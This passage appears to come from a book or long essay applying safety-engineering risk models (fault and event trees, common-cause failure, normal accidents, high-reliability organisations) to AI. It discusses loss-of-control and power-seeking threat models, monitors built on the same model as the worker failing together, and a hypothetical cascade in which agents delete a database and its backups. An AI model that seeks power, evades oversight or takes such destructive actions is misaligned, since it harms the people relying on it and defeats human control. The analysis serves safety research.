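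An *event tree* runs forwards from an initiating event, such as the agent's first attempt to copy itself, and splits at each defence into a branch where the defence works and a branch where it fails. Each branch has a probability that takes into account everything earlier on the path, and multiplying these along a path gives the probability of the whole path. Engineers often combine an event tree, which shows the order in which the defences come into play, with a fault tree, which gives the chance that each one fails. A *bow-tie diagram* joins the two trees in one picture, with a critical event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and defences marked on both sides.

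*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an AI example of each. Its event tree begins when a company releases a model that can write very convincing phishing messages. It then branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing security detects the new attack, and whether the attackers get into critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from a minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

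The critical event in the bow-tie is people losing effective control of a powerful AI agent. The defences on the left include adversarial testing and limits on the agent's computing power. Those on the right, which are supposed to limit the damage afterwards, include international shutdown protocols, incident response plans and human-in-the-loop oversight. Human oversight is a strange defence to rely on at that point. If people have lost effective control, it has probably failed already, and it is much less likely to work then than on an ordinary day.

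### What AI developers could borrow from reactors and aircraft

Most published attempts to estimate AI risk measure what a model can do. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, object that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate. They want developers to lay out the whole path from hazard to harm and quantify its steps, as the nuclear industry does.

That practice dates from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which was the first to combine fault trees and event trees systematically to estimate how likely reactor accidents were and how much harm they would do. The method became more widely used after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, a cascade of equipment failures and human errors of a kind that analysts had struggled to predict with older methods. Analysts now estimate, in three stages, how often a reactor core will suffer damage, how likely radioactive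 material is then to escape the containment building, and how that material would affect people and land outside.

Nuclear regulators use probabilities but also require *deterministic* analysis, in which engineers assume that a specified accident has happened, such as a major coolant pipe breaking while a safety system is out of action. They must show that the reactor would stay within fixed limits, no matter how rarely such pipes break. Aviation also uses both approaches. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, gives guidance on ranking hazards by likelihood and severity, but an airliner must also be able to climb away safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of the takeoff, however reliable its engines are.

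Touzet and colleagues want both risk estimates and guarantees for AI. In one arrangement they describe, developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the results, and regulators would compare them with limits set in advance. For the most severe harms, they think an estimate is not enough and the probability has to be zero. They concede that nobody can offer such a guarantee today. Developers do not assemble a model from parts they understand, so they cannot list its possible accidents in advance, and nobody can stage a real loss of control as a test. They therefore call for research into AI systems that can be proved safe.

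Their appeal to other industries is weaker on this point than they suggest, because deterministic rules do not reduce the probability of a crash to zero. An aircraft that meets the engine rule can survive the loss of one engine, but in January 2009 a flock of geese disabled both engines of an airliner climbing out of New York. Everyone on board survived only because the pilots managed to land on the Hudson River.

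The US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight rejects probabilistic assessments as grounds for certification because nobody can verify them. That objection has some force for AI too, because with so few accidents to count, most of the numbers would have to come from expert judgement. Touzet and colleagues answer that structured methods of questioning experts can reduce their bias, and that a rough number with an honest margin of error is more useful than none. This seems right for comparing risks, but it is less reassuring when a regulator has to decide whether a risk is below one in a million.

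### When one cause defeats several layers

If the layers of defence fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances:

P(all fail) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Failures are independent if learning of one would not change the odds of the others. If four layers each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, the chance that all four fail together is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. Much of the appeal of layered defence is that it can achieve this with layers that are each only 90 percent reliable.

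Now suppose that some shared cause defeats all four layers 2 percent of the time, while each layer still fails one time in ten overall. Someone who tested the layers one at a time would notice no difference. Of each layer's 10 percent, 2 now come from the shared cause and 8 from troubles of its own. In the 98 percent of cases where the shared cause is absent, each layer therefore fails with probability 0.08/0.98, about 0.082, and

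P(all fail) = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082⁴ ≈ 0.02004

The defences now fail together about 2 percent of the time, roughly 200 times more often than before. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so halving the chance of that cause would roughly halve the risk. Adding a fifth layer with the same weakness, or fixing every other fault in the first four, would hardly reduce it.

Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. The DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces, so that the crew could still control it after losing one or even two. In 1989, a fan disc in the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232 broke apart, and the fragments drained all three systems, whose pipes ran close together in the tail. The crew could steer only by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and more than 100 of the 296 people on board died in the crash landing. At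 the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to insulation, and the fire damaged cables that several safety systems depended on.

In AI, the plainest example is a company that uses one model as both worker and monitor. One copy writes code and another checks it for anything dangerous. If training led the worker to treat a harmful command as routine, it probably had the same effect on the monitor. A monitor built on a different model might make just as many mistakes and still protect the company better, because its mistakes would differ from the worker's. Even then, the two models' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, since developers train their models on much of the same text. Two defences can also fail together because they share a password or a server.

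Competitive pressure usually works less abruptly. A company racing a rival may shorten its tests, give the agent broad access to save time, make the monitor less sensitive so that it interrupts people less, and put off rehearsing a shutdown. Each layer still has some chance of working, but all of them get worse together. Suppose that half of all companies are in this state and that each of their four layers fails 18 percent of the time, while at the other companies each layer fails 2 percent of the time. The average is still one in ten. The chance that all four fail, averaged over the companies, is

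(0.18⁴ + 0.02⁴) / 2 ≈ 0.0005, or about 1 in 1,900

This probability is five times the figure for independent layers, and nearly all of it comes from the companies in a hurry. It is still far below the 2 percent in the earlier example. On these numbers, a blind spot shared by every layer is much more dangerous than pressure that makes every layer somewhat worse.

An outsider who thinks a particular company is equally likely to be careful or hurried should also put the chance of total failure at 1 in 1,900, even if nothing in the company physically connects the four layers. Being unsure about one fact that affects all four layers has the same effect on a forecast as a shared cause.

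For these reasons, Touzet and colleagues recommend methods that represent dependence explicitly. One is the *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which events influence which, with a probability for each event given the ones that feed into it. Another is the *copula*, a function that describes how several uncertain quantities vary together without explaining why. With either method, the analyst has to state an assumption about dependence, which stays implicit when the probabilities are simply multiplied, but must still work out which assumption is right.

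Testing the layers together can help reveal a shared cause of failure. If the four layers in the first example were independent, 100 combined trials would almost certainly produce no total failure. With the shared cause, the chance of at least one total failure would be about 87 percent. But the trials have to include the circumstances that defeat every layer at once, and these are easy to leave out when the people who designed the defences also design the tests.

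### Four ways for humanity to survive

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply the Swiss cheese model to the question of whether AI will destroy humanity. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Destruction here means extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in the population, or people losing the ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. It would not be enough for AI systems to hold political power. The philosophers consider a period of a few thousand years.

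If humanity survives, one of the premises must be false, and they describe two ways for each to fail. These are their four layers of safety:

- *Technical plateau.* Building extremely powerful AI turns out to be too hard. They doubt this, because AI may help to improve AI, and because millions of systems with merely human abilities, running much of the economy and many weapons, could be dangerous enough.
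- *Cultural plateau.* Humanity bans the research. For this, governments would have to agree that the danger is real, give up large benefits and trust their rivals to do the same. The authors think a frightening accident is a likelier route to a ban than calm reflection.
- *Alignment.* Powerful systems exist but have no goal that leads them to destroy humanity. Indifference would be enough. But AI systems and people may compete for resources and for control, and if one system proved indifferent to people, companies would go on to build others that were more useful to them.
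- *Oversight.* Some powerful systems would destroy humanity if they could, but people reliably detect and disable them. Every method of doing this passes through something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and over thousands of years even small risks add up.

Cappelen and colleagues then multiply together the chances that each of four layers fails, given that all the layers before it have failed. The layers are, in order, the technical plateau, the cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. They do this for several imaginary forecasters, who give each layer the following chances of success if the earlier layers have failed.

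| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They reject the strong optimist's numbers because of the difficulties they have raised for every layer, and conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". They argue that optimists need a great deal of confidence to avoid this conclusion. Someone who thinks a plateau is 80 percent likely must also believe that, if there is no plateau, alignment or oversight would succeed at least 75 percent of the time.

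That is less demanding than it sounds, because two layers that each work half the time will between them succeed 75 percent of the time. Anyone who gives each of the four layers more than about a 53 percent chance of working must put the chance that all four fail below 5 percent. At 70 percent each, it is below 1 percent. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the objections to the layers bring a typical one down to about even odds. They may well do so, but the multiplication does not establish it.

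(There are two slips in their arithmetic. For a forecaster who gives each layer between 5 and 25 percent, they put the chance of destruction between 24 and 81 percent. The lower figure should be about 32 percent. They also write that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times likelier than the pessimist does. That is the ratio between their chances of destruction. Their chances of survival differ by a factor of about three.)

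Cappelen and colleagues' formula is exact however closely the layers are connected, because each probability it multiplies is conditional on the earlier failures. But those probabilities are hard to estimate. A forecaster has to judge oversight, for example, in a world where people have already built extremely powerful AI, failed to ban it and failed to align it. If they could not align the systems because they did not understand them, they will probably have trouble overseeing them too. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap, and that AI systems in conflict with humanity would be harder to control. If the "alignment fan" had overlooked this, and after considering it lowered the chance that oversight succeeds from 40 to 20 percent, the chance of destruction would rise from 21.6 to 28.8 percent.

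Dependence between defences can also reduce the risk. Once the technical plateau has failed as a defence and people can see what powerful AI does, they may find it easier to agree on a ban than they do now.

### Replies from other philosophers

The journal *Philosophy of AI* published several responses with the paper. In *Defending Alignment* (2025), Svarc argues that the paper never substantiates its claim that very powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. If this argument led the moderate optimist to raise the chance of alignment from 50 to 90 percent, the chance of destruction would fall from 6.25 to 1.25 percent. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they doubt people could deter systems vastly more powerful than themselves. They add that over thousands of years, even nation-states pose a serious risk of causing an extinction-level catastrophe.

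Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), questions whether the four layers are really layers, using the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A *decisive* risk is the risk of an abrupt disaster that someone with central control could set off, such as nuclear war. An *accumulative* risk builds up as connected systems gradually weaken, until some shock brings them down together. Her example is a financial crisis in which no single bank could wreck the economy, but years of shrinking reserves have left all of them fragile.

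If AI creates accumulative risks, a technical plateau does not end the danger. Societies could still install ordinary AI systems throughout their economies, armies and governments until the whole system became brittle. In the diagram, this path to disaster goes around a layer instead of through it. The moderate optimist thinks there is a 75 percent chance that one of the plateaus holds. If there were still a 4 percent risk of an accumulative disaster in that case, the total risk would rise from 6.25 to 9.25 percent.

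Cappelen and colleagues could reply that they define a system as "extremely powerful" if it has the capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival, so a world in which AI could bring humanity down has not reached a technical plateau. But this does not lower the total risk. If ordinary systems can be dangerous once there are enough of them, a technical plateau defined this way is much less likely than it seemed.

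Vredenburgh also links accumulative risks to the chance of a ban. Before the financial crisis, a bank that ran short of cash could borrow from another, so small failures did not bring stricter rules. A society that depended on fragile AI systems might likewise have no frightening accident until it was too late for one to be useful as a warning. An accident-driven ban would then be least likely where the danger had been building up unnoticed.

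### Carlsmith's argument and the multiple-stage fallacy

The best-known calculation of this type came a few years earlier. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 would follow if six premises were all true. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones held:

1. People can build, at a bearable cost, AI systems that make plans, understand their strategic position and outperform the best humans at important tasks (65 percent).
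2. There are strong incentives to build and use them (80 percent).
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40 percent).
4. Some of the systems that people put to use seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 percent).
5. This goes on until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power (40 percent).
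6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

The product is about 5 percent, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10.

Carlsmith's argument has the same logical form as the argument about survival stories. Disaster requires every premise to be true, so denying any one of them describes a way to survive. Cappelen and colleagues think the framing still matters because it changes who seems to owe an explanation. A sceptic can respond to Carlsmith's list by picking out the most speculative premise and stopping there, whereas responding to the survival stories means naming a layer of defence that will hold.

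The framing can also affect the numbers. A reader who has no idea what to think and puts 50 percent beside every item will get 6.25 percent from the four layers and 1.6 percent from the six premises, only because the second list is longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, named this weakness the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him roughly even odds at each, and arrived at about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination the following year.

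One surprising result does not discredit a forecast, since things with a 2 percent chance do happen. But breaking a forecast into stages can push the estimate down in several ways. People tend to judge each stage by what they know today, when they should assume that the earlier stages have been passed. A candidate who has survived four stages has shown strengths that nobody could be sure of at the start, so his odds at the fifth should be better. People are also reluctant to assign 97 or 99 percent, even to a step that is nearly certain. Lower figures at each step greatly reduce the final estimate. Six steps at 95 percent each give 74 percent, while six at 80 percent give 26 percent.

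The remaining problem is that a list describes only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith's figure covers AI systems that seek power, and leaves out misuse and the slow fragility that worries Vredenburgh. In a fault tree, these would be further branches under an OR gate. If Carlsmith's route and three others each had an independent 5 percent chance, the total would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. Even on a single route, a system may have more than one opportunity to get past the defences.

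The usual reply is that leaving out steps makes a forecast too high. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. One group rated the likelihood of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break, and another rated the likelihood of a break for any reason. The first group gave higher estimates, even though an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break for any reason. The detail made the story easier to picture. A vivid account of an AI escaping its developers has the same appeal, and it may leave out the people who would notice and try to stop it, which amounts to assuming that they fail.

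Both sides have a point, and a properly made estimate would not be open to either complaint. Splitting a step in two leaves the result unchanged as long as the second half is conditional on the first:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

A forecaster can check an estimate by working out the probability of the same outcome in two steps and again in six. If the answers differ widely, the forecaster chose some of the numbers without enough thought. The check applies to both low and high estimates, so accusing a calculation of the "multiple-stage fallacy" is a reason to re-examine it, but not to dismiss it.

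Taking earlier failures as given can also lower the estimate. Carlsmith's fifth premise is conditional on AI systems having already done a trillion dollars of damage. That suggests the systems are capable and the early defences were poor, but it also means that governments everywhere know about the problem and have an overwhelming reason to act. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger, and much of the disagreement about the final number comes from questions like this.

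### What "many things must go wrong" implies

If a catastrophe requires several failures, it cannot be more likely than the least likely of them. One layer that fails only once in a million times, whatever has happened to the others, therefore makes the catastrophe very unlikely along any path that must pass through it. Having many layers does not by itself make the catastrophe unlikely. Suppose the first of four layers fails one time in ten, and each of the rest fails nine times in ten once those before it have failed. All four then fail together 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 1 in 10,000 in the earlier example, which also required four failures.

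A developer who lists six safeguards has not yet given a reason to think the risk is small. It would be more informative to explain how well the last safeguard would work after the other five had failed. If the last safeguard is a team that can switch the system off, its effectiveness depends on whether anyone would have alerted the team and whether the switch runs through the same servers as everything else.

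People are confident in airliners because airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year and very few crash. The layers of defence help to explain that record, but people learned how well the layers work together from the record itself.

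## Normal accidents in complex and tightly coupled systems

Fault trees are useful only if an analyst can list the ways a system might fail. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that nobody can do this for some systems, because their parts interact in too many unexpected ways and trouble spreads before anyone understands it. He called accidents in these systems *normal accidents*, or system accidents. By "normal" he meant that they follow from the system's design and will happen eventually, however well people run it, not that they are frequent.

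### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, moisture from a blocked water filter tripped valves that controlled the flow of cold water into the cooling system. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves in their pipes closed after maintenance, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut itself down, but its fuel still gave off heat. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened to relieve it.

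The valve should have closed again within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators thought it had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open. Other readings led them to believe that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, although the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

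Downer (2010) uses this sequence in *Anatomy of a Disaster* to explain Perrow's reasoning, though he mistakenly says the relief valve failed to open. Any large plant has a few stuck valves and hidden indicator lights on an ordinary day, and engineers cannot eliminate them all. Nothing distinguished these faults from thousands of others that never hurt anyone. Perrow concluded that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

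### Complexity and coupling

Perrow thought two properties made a system prone to such accidents. The first is *interactive complexity*, where parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see directly. On an assembly line, by contrast, a broken machine holds up the next one and everybody can see why. The second is *tight coupling*, where there is little time or slack to stop a disturbance from spreading between parts. A university is complex but loosely coupled. If a lecturer falls ill, the consequences may be hard to trace, but there is time to sort them out.

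Perrow charted whole industries by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. Most of the examples below come from the summary in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021).

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions, aircraft |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing, single-goal agencies | Universities, military expeditions |

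A complex system has too many possible combinations of failures for analysts to examine them all beforehand. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts and about 166 million groups of three. If each group of three had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of failing together in a harmful way, such a failure would occur about once every six years on average. In a linear system, nearly all of these combinations are harmless because the parts in them do not interact.

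Perrow also saw an organisational dilemma in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Their complexity requires people on the spot who are free to work out what is happening, but their tight coupling requires drilled responses that everyone follows immediately, since there is no time for discussion. He doubted that one organisation could do both, and he thought society should give up nuclear power.

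### How a safety device can cause an accident

The relief valve at Three Mile Island was a safety device, and so was the misleading light, which the plant's owners had installed after the valve stuck open during an earlier test. Each device added parts that could fail and readings that operators could misunderstand. Williams and Yampolskiy mention two pressure gauges at the plant that disagreed and confused the operators more than a single gauge would have.

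Backups can also make people bolder. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the booster joint on *Challenger* had a second O-ring in case the first failed. This somewhat reassured the managers who approved the launch, but the failure of the first ring led the second to fail too.

Leveson and colleagues accept Perrow's argument about backups but reject his conclusion that accidents are inevitable. Duplicating parts is only one way to make a system safer, and in their view one of the least effective. An engineer can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, add slack between two processes, or shape two plugs so that nobody can connect them wrongly. These changes often make a system simpler, so Perrow's case for inevitability fails if it rests on the claim that every safety measure adds complexity.

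### Organisations that rarely have accidents

While Perrow studied disasters, researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, looked for organisations that had hardly any despite doing dangerous work for years. They called these *high-reliability organisations*. Their best-known cases were US air traffic control and two Navy aircraft carriers.

A carrier's crew lands jets on a short, moving deck. At least three people share control over the setting of the arresting gear that catches each jet, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. The researchers believed that such organisations escape Perrow's dilemma by providing training and a shared concern for safety from the centre, so that leaders can trust people at the edge to act on their own. The psychologist Karl Weick and his colleagues added that these organisations worry constantly about failure, distrust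 simple explanations, and in a crisis let whoever has the most relevant experience decide.

Leveson and colleagues doubt that the culture deserves so much of the credit. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors with controlled handovers and keeping aircraft far enough apart that a controller usually has time to correct a mistake. (The helicopter route in Washington lacked this slack.) The researchers who credited the culture had also watched the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could postpone flying in bad weather with few consequences.

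The sailor's authority is also limited to calling off a landing, which is nearly always safe over open sea. At a busy airport, an airplane that abandons its landing may come close to another taking off from a crossing runway. An AI company that lets any employee pause an agent is following the aircraft carrier's example only if pausing is safe, and it may not be when the agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records.

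The researchers chose organisations for their good records and then described their habits, so their work cannot show that the habits produced the records. La Porte wrote that people in these organisations know almost everything technical about what they are doing, and that their technology changes slowly. Neither is true of companies that build advanced AI. These companies might well benefit from adopting the habits of an aircraft carrier's crew, but the carriers' example gives little reason to expect the same results.

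### How problems build up unnoticed

The British sociologist Barry Turner proposed a third account in the 1970s, before either school existed. He found that the disasters he studied followed a long period when warnings accumulated and nobody acted on them, because people misread the signs or each knew only some of the facts. His account became known as *disaster incubation theory*, and the normalization of deviance is one way incubation can happen.

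Turner's account fits Three Mile Island better than Perrow's admirers tend to admit. The full sequence of the 1979 accident may have been unforeseeable, but its most dangerous part had already happened in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The same kind of valve stuck open there, and the operators also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the fault in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote memos urging the company to warn other plants, but it did not do so in time.

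In 2009, Samir Shrivastava, Karan Sonpar and Federica Pazzaglia tried to reconcile normal accident theory with high-reliability theory by considering how organisations change over time. In Williams and Yampolskiy's account of the proposal, a well-run organisation starts out as the high-reliability researchers describe. Its members then gradually adapt the written procedures to make their own work easier, which the sociologist Scott Snook called "practical drift". The parts of the organisation come to depend on each other less, and small problems remain manageable. When an emergency or an unusual mission suddenly requires everyone to work closely together again, they are no longer used to it and the situation is too complex for them to follow, so a normal accident results.

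Snook developed the idea from an April 1994 case in which two American fighter pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. During three years of mostly quiet patrols, the fighter and helicopter crews had settled into separate routines, with different radio frequencies and identification codes. These differences did no harm until the crews met in the same airspace.

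Perrow rejected the reconciliation. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), Shrivastava and his co-authors' reply to him, reports his main objection, that complexity and coupling belong to a system's design and do not depend on how long it has been running. This is true of pipes and valves, but the links between groups of people change with time, and the shootdown is hard to explain without that change. A more serious weakness is that the reconciliation makes high-reliability theory almost impossible to refute. Whenever a model organisation has a disaster, its admirers can reply that it must already have drifted and stopped being a high-reliability organisation.

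Shrivastava and his co-authors also remark that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if the accident is likely to come long after the system has been scrapped. That depends on how many such systems there are. Leveson and colleagues mention a calculation that reactors of the Chernobyl design would run for 10,000 years on average between failures. Suppose, generously, that this was the true rate of serious accidents. The chance of at least one accident in T years of operation is

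1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^T

If a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each year, the chance of an accident over 40 years is about 0.4 percent. For 400 such reactors running equally long, the chance of at least one accident is about 80 percent. An accident can also happen early in a reactor's life, as at Chernobyl, where the reactor that exploded was in its third year. A company that runs 10,000 copies of an AI agent accumulates 10,000 years of operation in one year, so an accident that is very unlikely for any single copy may be quite likely for the company.

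### Applying the theory to AI

In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, Maas (2018), a legal scholar then at the University of Copenhagen, made an early argument that AI belongs among the systems Perrow considered most prone to normal accidents, those that are both complex and tightly coupled. He gives four reasons. AI systems are complex and opaque, so after a failure it may be unclear whether a sensor, the training data or an attacker was responsible. They are tightly coupled and fast, especially when connected to large networks. The people who build and run them have goals besides safety, such as meeting a deadline. Finally, competition makes these problems worse, above all in war, where opponents try to deceive each other's systems and a side that slows down may lose.

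Maas adds that opacity makes it harder to learn from near misses. If people can't recognize an AI system's near misses from outside, they may get few warnings before a serious failure. He also expects monitoring programs and automatic shutdowns to fail in their own ways and to give people false confidence. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft that their software had misidentified. The crews were supposed to check the software's identifications, but they had come to trust them.

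Maas allows for exceptions. A biased program that advises judges on sentencing can do great harm, but a court works slowly enough for someone to examine the advice before acting on it. In fields such as healthcare, where everyone has an interest in safe operation, even rivals have a reason to share what they learn.

His recommendations, which he calls largely speculative, follow from the theory. He says regulators should look for ways to make AI systems less opaque or less tightly coupled, and limit their speed or autonomy outside the settings they were designed for. They should also encourage companies to share incident reports and use varied designs, so that one flaw does not cause everything to fail, and should not rely on a human supervisor alone. Varied designs involve a trade-off that Perrow would have recognised, because a mixture of models is less exposed to a common-cause failure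 but probably harder to predict.

Williams and Yampolskiy turned the theory into a scoring method. An analyst rates the coupling around an AI system as low, medium or high, and its interactions as linear, moderate or complex. A table converts these two ratings into a risk of a system accident, from low to catastrophic. Separate scores cover how much energy the system handles, how well people understand the technology, and whether operators would notice a fault in time to correct it.

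One of their examples is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew after users manipulated it into posting hate speech. They rate both its coupling and its complexity as high, because messages on a social network spread fast and unpredictably. Those ratings put it in the "catastrophic" category in their table, although they call the risk only "high" in the text. The energy involved was tiny, so the expected damage to others is low. They suggest that a person should have approved every post, which would have loosened the coupling by delaying what the chatbot wrote from reaching the public.

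The remedy is sensible, but one hardly needs the scores to reach it, and any Twitter account would get the same two ratings. They also advise adding centralised control around the AI system when the risk is medium or higher. This rule is harder to follow, because they have already explained that centralisation increases coupling.

Groups of AI agents that work together probably fit Perrow's description better than a single chatbot does. Suppose 50 agents maintain a company's software and rely on one another's notes. One agent wrongly records that a database is no longer in use. A second removes the database's backups to save money, and a third deletes the database. Each acted reasonably on the information it had, and all this could happen before any employee reads the first note.

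Financial markets have already had an accident of this type, involving programs much simpler than advanced AI. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive the value of American shares down and back up by hundreds of billions of dollars within about half an hour. The fall in a key futures market stopped after the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. The pause created enough slack for buyers to return without anyone first having to understand the cause.

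Calling such an event a system accident can also be an excuse. An essay on AIhub objects to explaining cascading failures by "autonomous behavior", because this hides the people who decided to use the agents and chose their permissions. This is consistent with Perrow's argument, since he defended the operators in order to direct attention to those who decide which systems to build. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) likewise describes serious incidents as an "inevitable risk" of putting powerful AI into critical infrastructure, but people could fix most of the problems it lists, such as late detection and response plans that exist only on paper.

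### Catastrophes that accumulate

Perrow's accidents unfold in minutes or hours. The accumulative risks that Vredenburgh raised build up over years, unlike decisive risks, which strike abruptly. Kasirzadeh (2024) gives a fuller account of accumulative risks in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Her examples of harms include disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs, and she thinks the eventual collapse could be permanent.

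This path resembles incubation followed by a normal accident. It differs from a slow chain of events, in which every link is necessary, because no single harm needs to be. If a society could absorb a shock of 100 units, harms from AI reduced this capacity by 6 units a year, and repairs restored 4, a shock of 40 units would become fatal after 30 years. Preventing one harm of 1 unit would postpone that date by only six months, whereas raising repairs to 6 units a year would stop the decline. An investigator who asked which harm caused the collapse would find that almost none passed the strict counterfactual test.

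If Kasirzadeh is right, looking for the weakest layer of defence is the wrong approach to this kind of risk, and governments should focus more on how fast institutions recover. The last step of the hypothesis, that the collapse would be permanent, is the most open to doubt. Societies have survived financial crises, epidemics and wars that spread through many institutions at once, so the hypothesis needs a reason why they would not recover from this collapse.

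### Can anyone test the theory?

A useful theory of accidents should identify dangerous systems before they fail, but Perrow admitted in a footnote that he may have judged each industry's complexity and coupling from his rough idea of how often it had system accidents. He suggested testing the chart on systems he had not included, using stricter definitions.

Leveson and colleagues think the chart already fails. Nuclear weapons and airliners are in the dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners crash very rarely. Mining ranks low on the chart but has always been dangerous. They also cite chemical plants as a dangerous form of manufacturing, a category Perrow rated as safe. This is unfair, since he classified chemical plants separately and put them near nuclear reactors.

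Perrow could answer that his theory concerns only system accidents, and that most miners die in simpler ones, such as a roof collapse. That answer is legitimate, but if investigators decide only afterwards whether an accident was a system accident, and if "inevitable" has no time limit, then no safety record could count against the theory. For example, the political scientist Scott Sagan collected a long history of close calls with nuclear weapons, which can be read either as luck that cannot last or as defences that worked every time.

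Leveson and colleagues recommend rating particular designs instead of whole industries, and comparing only systems that could do similar kinds of harm. They note that spacecraft designers leave a great deal of slack in missions that Perrow called tightly coupled. But the ratings are still rough. Williams and Yampolskiy concede that the difference between linear and complex is "ultimately subjective", because a process that baffles a beginner may be simple to an expert. They also estimated that a robot vacuum cleaner could do at most a few hundred dollars' worth of damage, but added in a footnote that one had caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to free her.

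AI developers could test Perrow's theory better than he could. They could give identical groups of agents the same work in a simulated company, plant one false record, and vary only the delay before one agent's output reaches the next. If Perrow is right about coupling, the error should spread further in groups with shorter delays. Equal spread across all the groups would be evidence against his theory.

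Aviation remains the most awkward case for Perrow. Downer points out in a *Book Review* of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls* that, at the accident rate of 1929, today's airlines would have more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. The high-reliability school can credit the airlines' culture, including their willingness to report mistakes. Leveson and colleagues credit engineers who added slack. A defender of Perrow can accept the engineering explanation, since his theory recommends reducing coupling, and can add that crashes still happen.

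Downer offers a different explanation, using the example of an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of fuselage at 24,000 feet in April 1988, killing a flight attendant. The designers had divided the airplane's skin into small panels so that any crack would stop at the edge of a panel and let the air out gently. They had good evidence that this would work, but they were wrong. Downer calls this an *epistemic accident*, one that results from a reasonable but mistaken belief about how a technology behaves. Engineers can learn a lot from an epistemic accident because it will recur in similar machines until someone corrects the belief, whereas they learn little from a normal accident, which is a coincidence that will probably never recur. He expects epistemic accidents mostly in highly innovative systems, a description that fits AI at least as well as Perrow's does.

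Downer's *Rational Accidents* argues that tests and calculations could never have established that jetliners are as reliable as they have turned out to be. Manufacturers achieved this reliability by changing their designs slowly and correcting them after each crash, over an enormous number of flights. AI developers who replace a model every few months give up much of this advantage, because the record they have built up describes a system they no longer run.

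## Accidents as failures of control rather than chains of events

The models described so far explain an accident by finding what failed, such as a valve, a pilot or a layer of defence. Nancy Leveson thinks they miss an important group of accidents, in which every part works as specified. Her *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) treats safety as a problem of control. On this view, an accident happens because nothing kept the system within safe limits, whether or not any part broke.

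### Leveson's case against event chains

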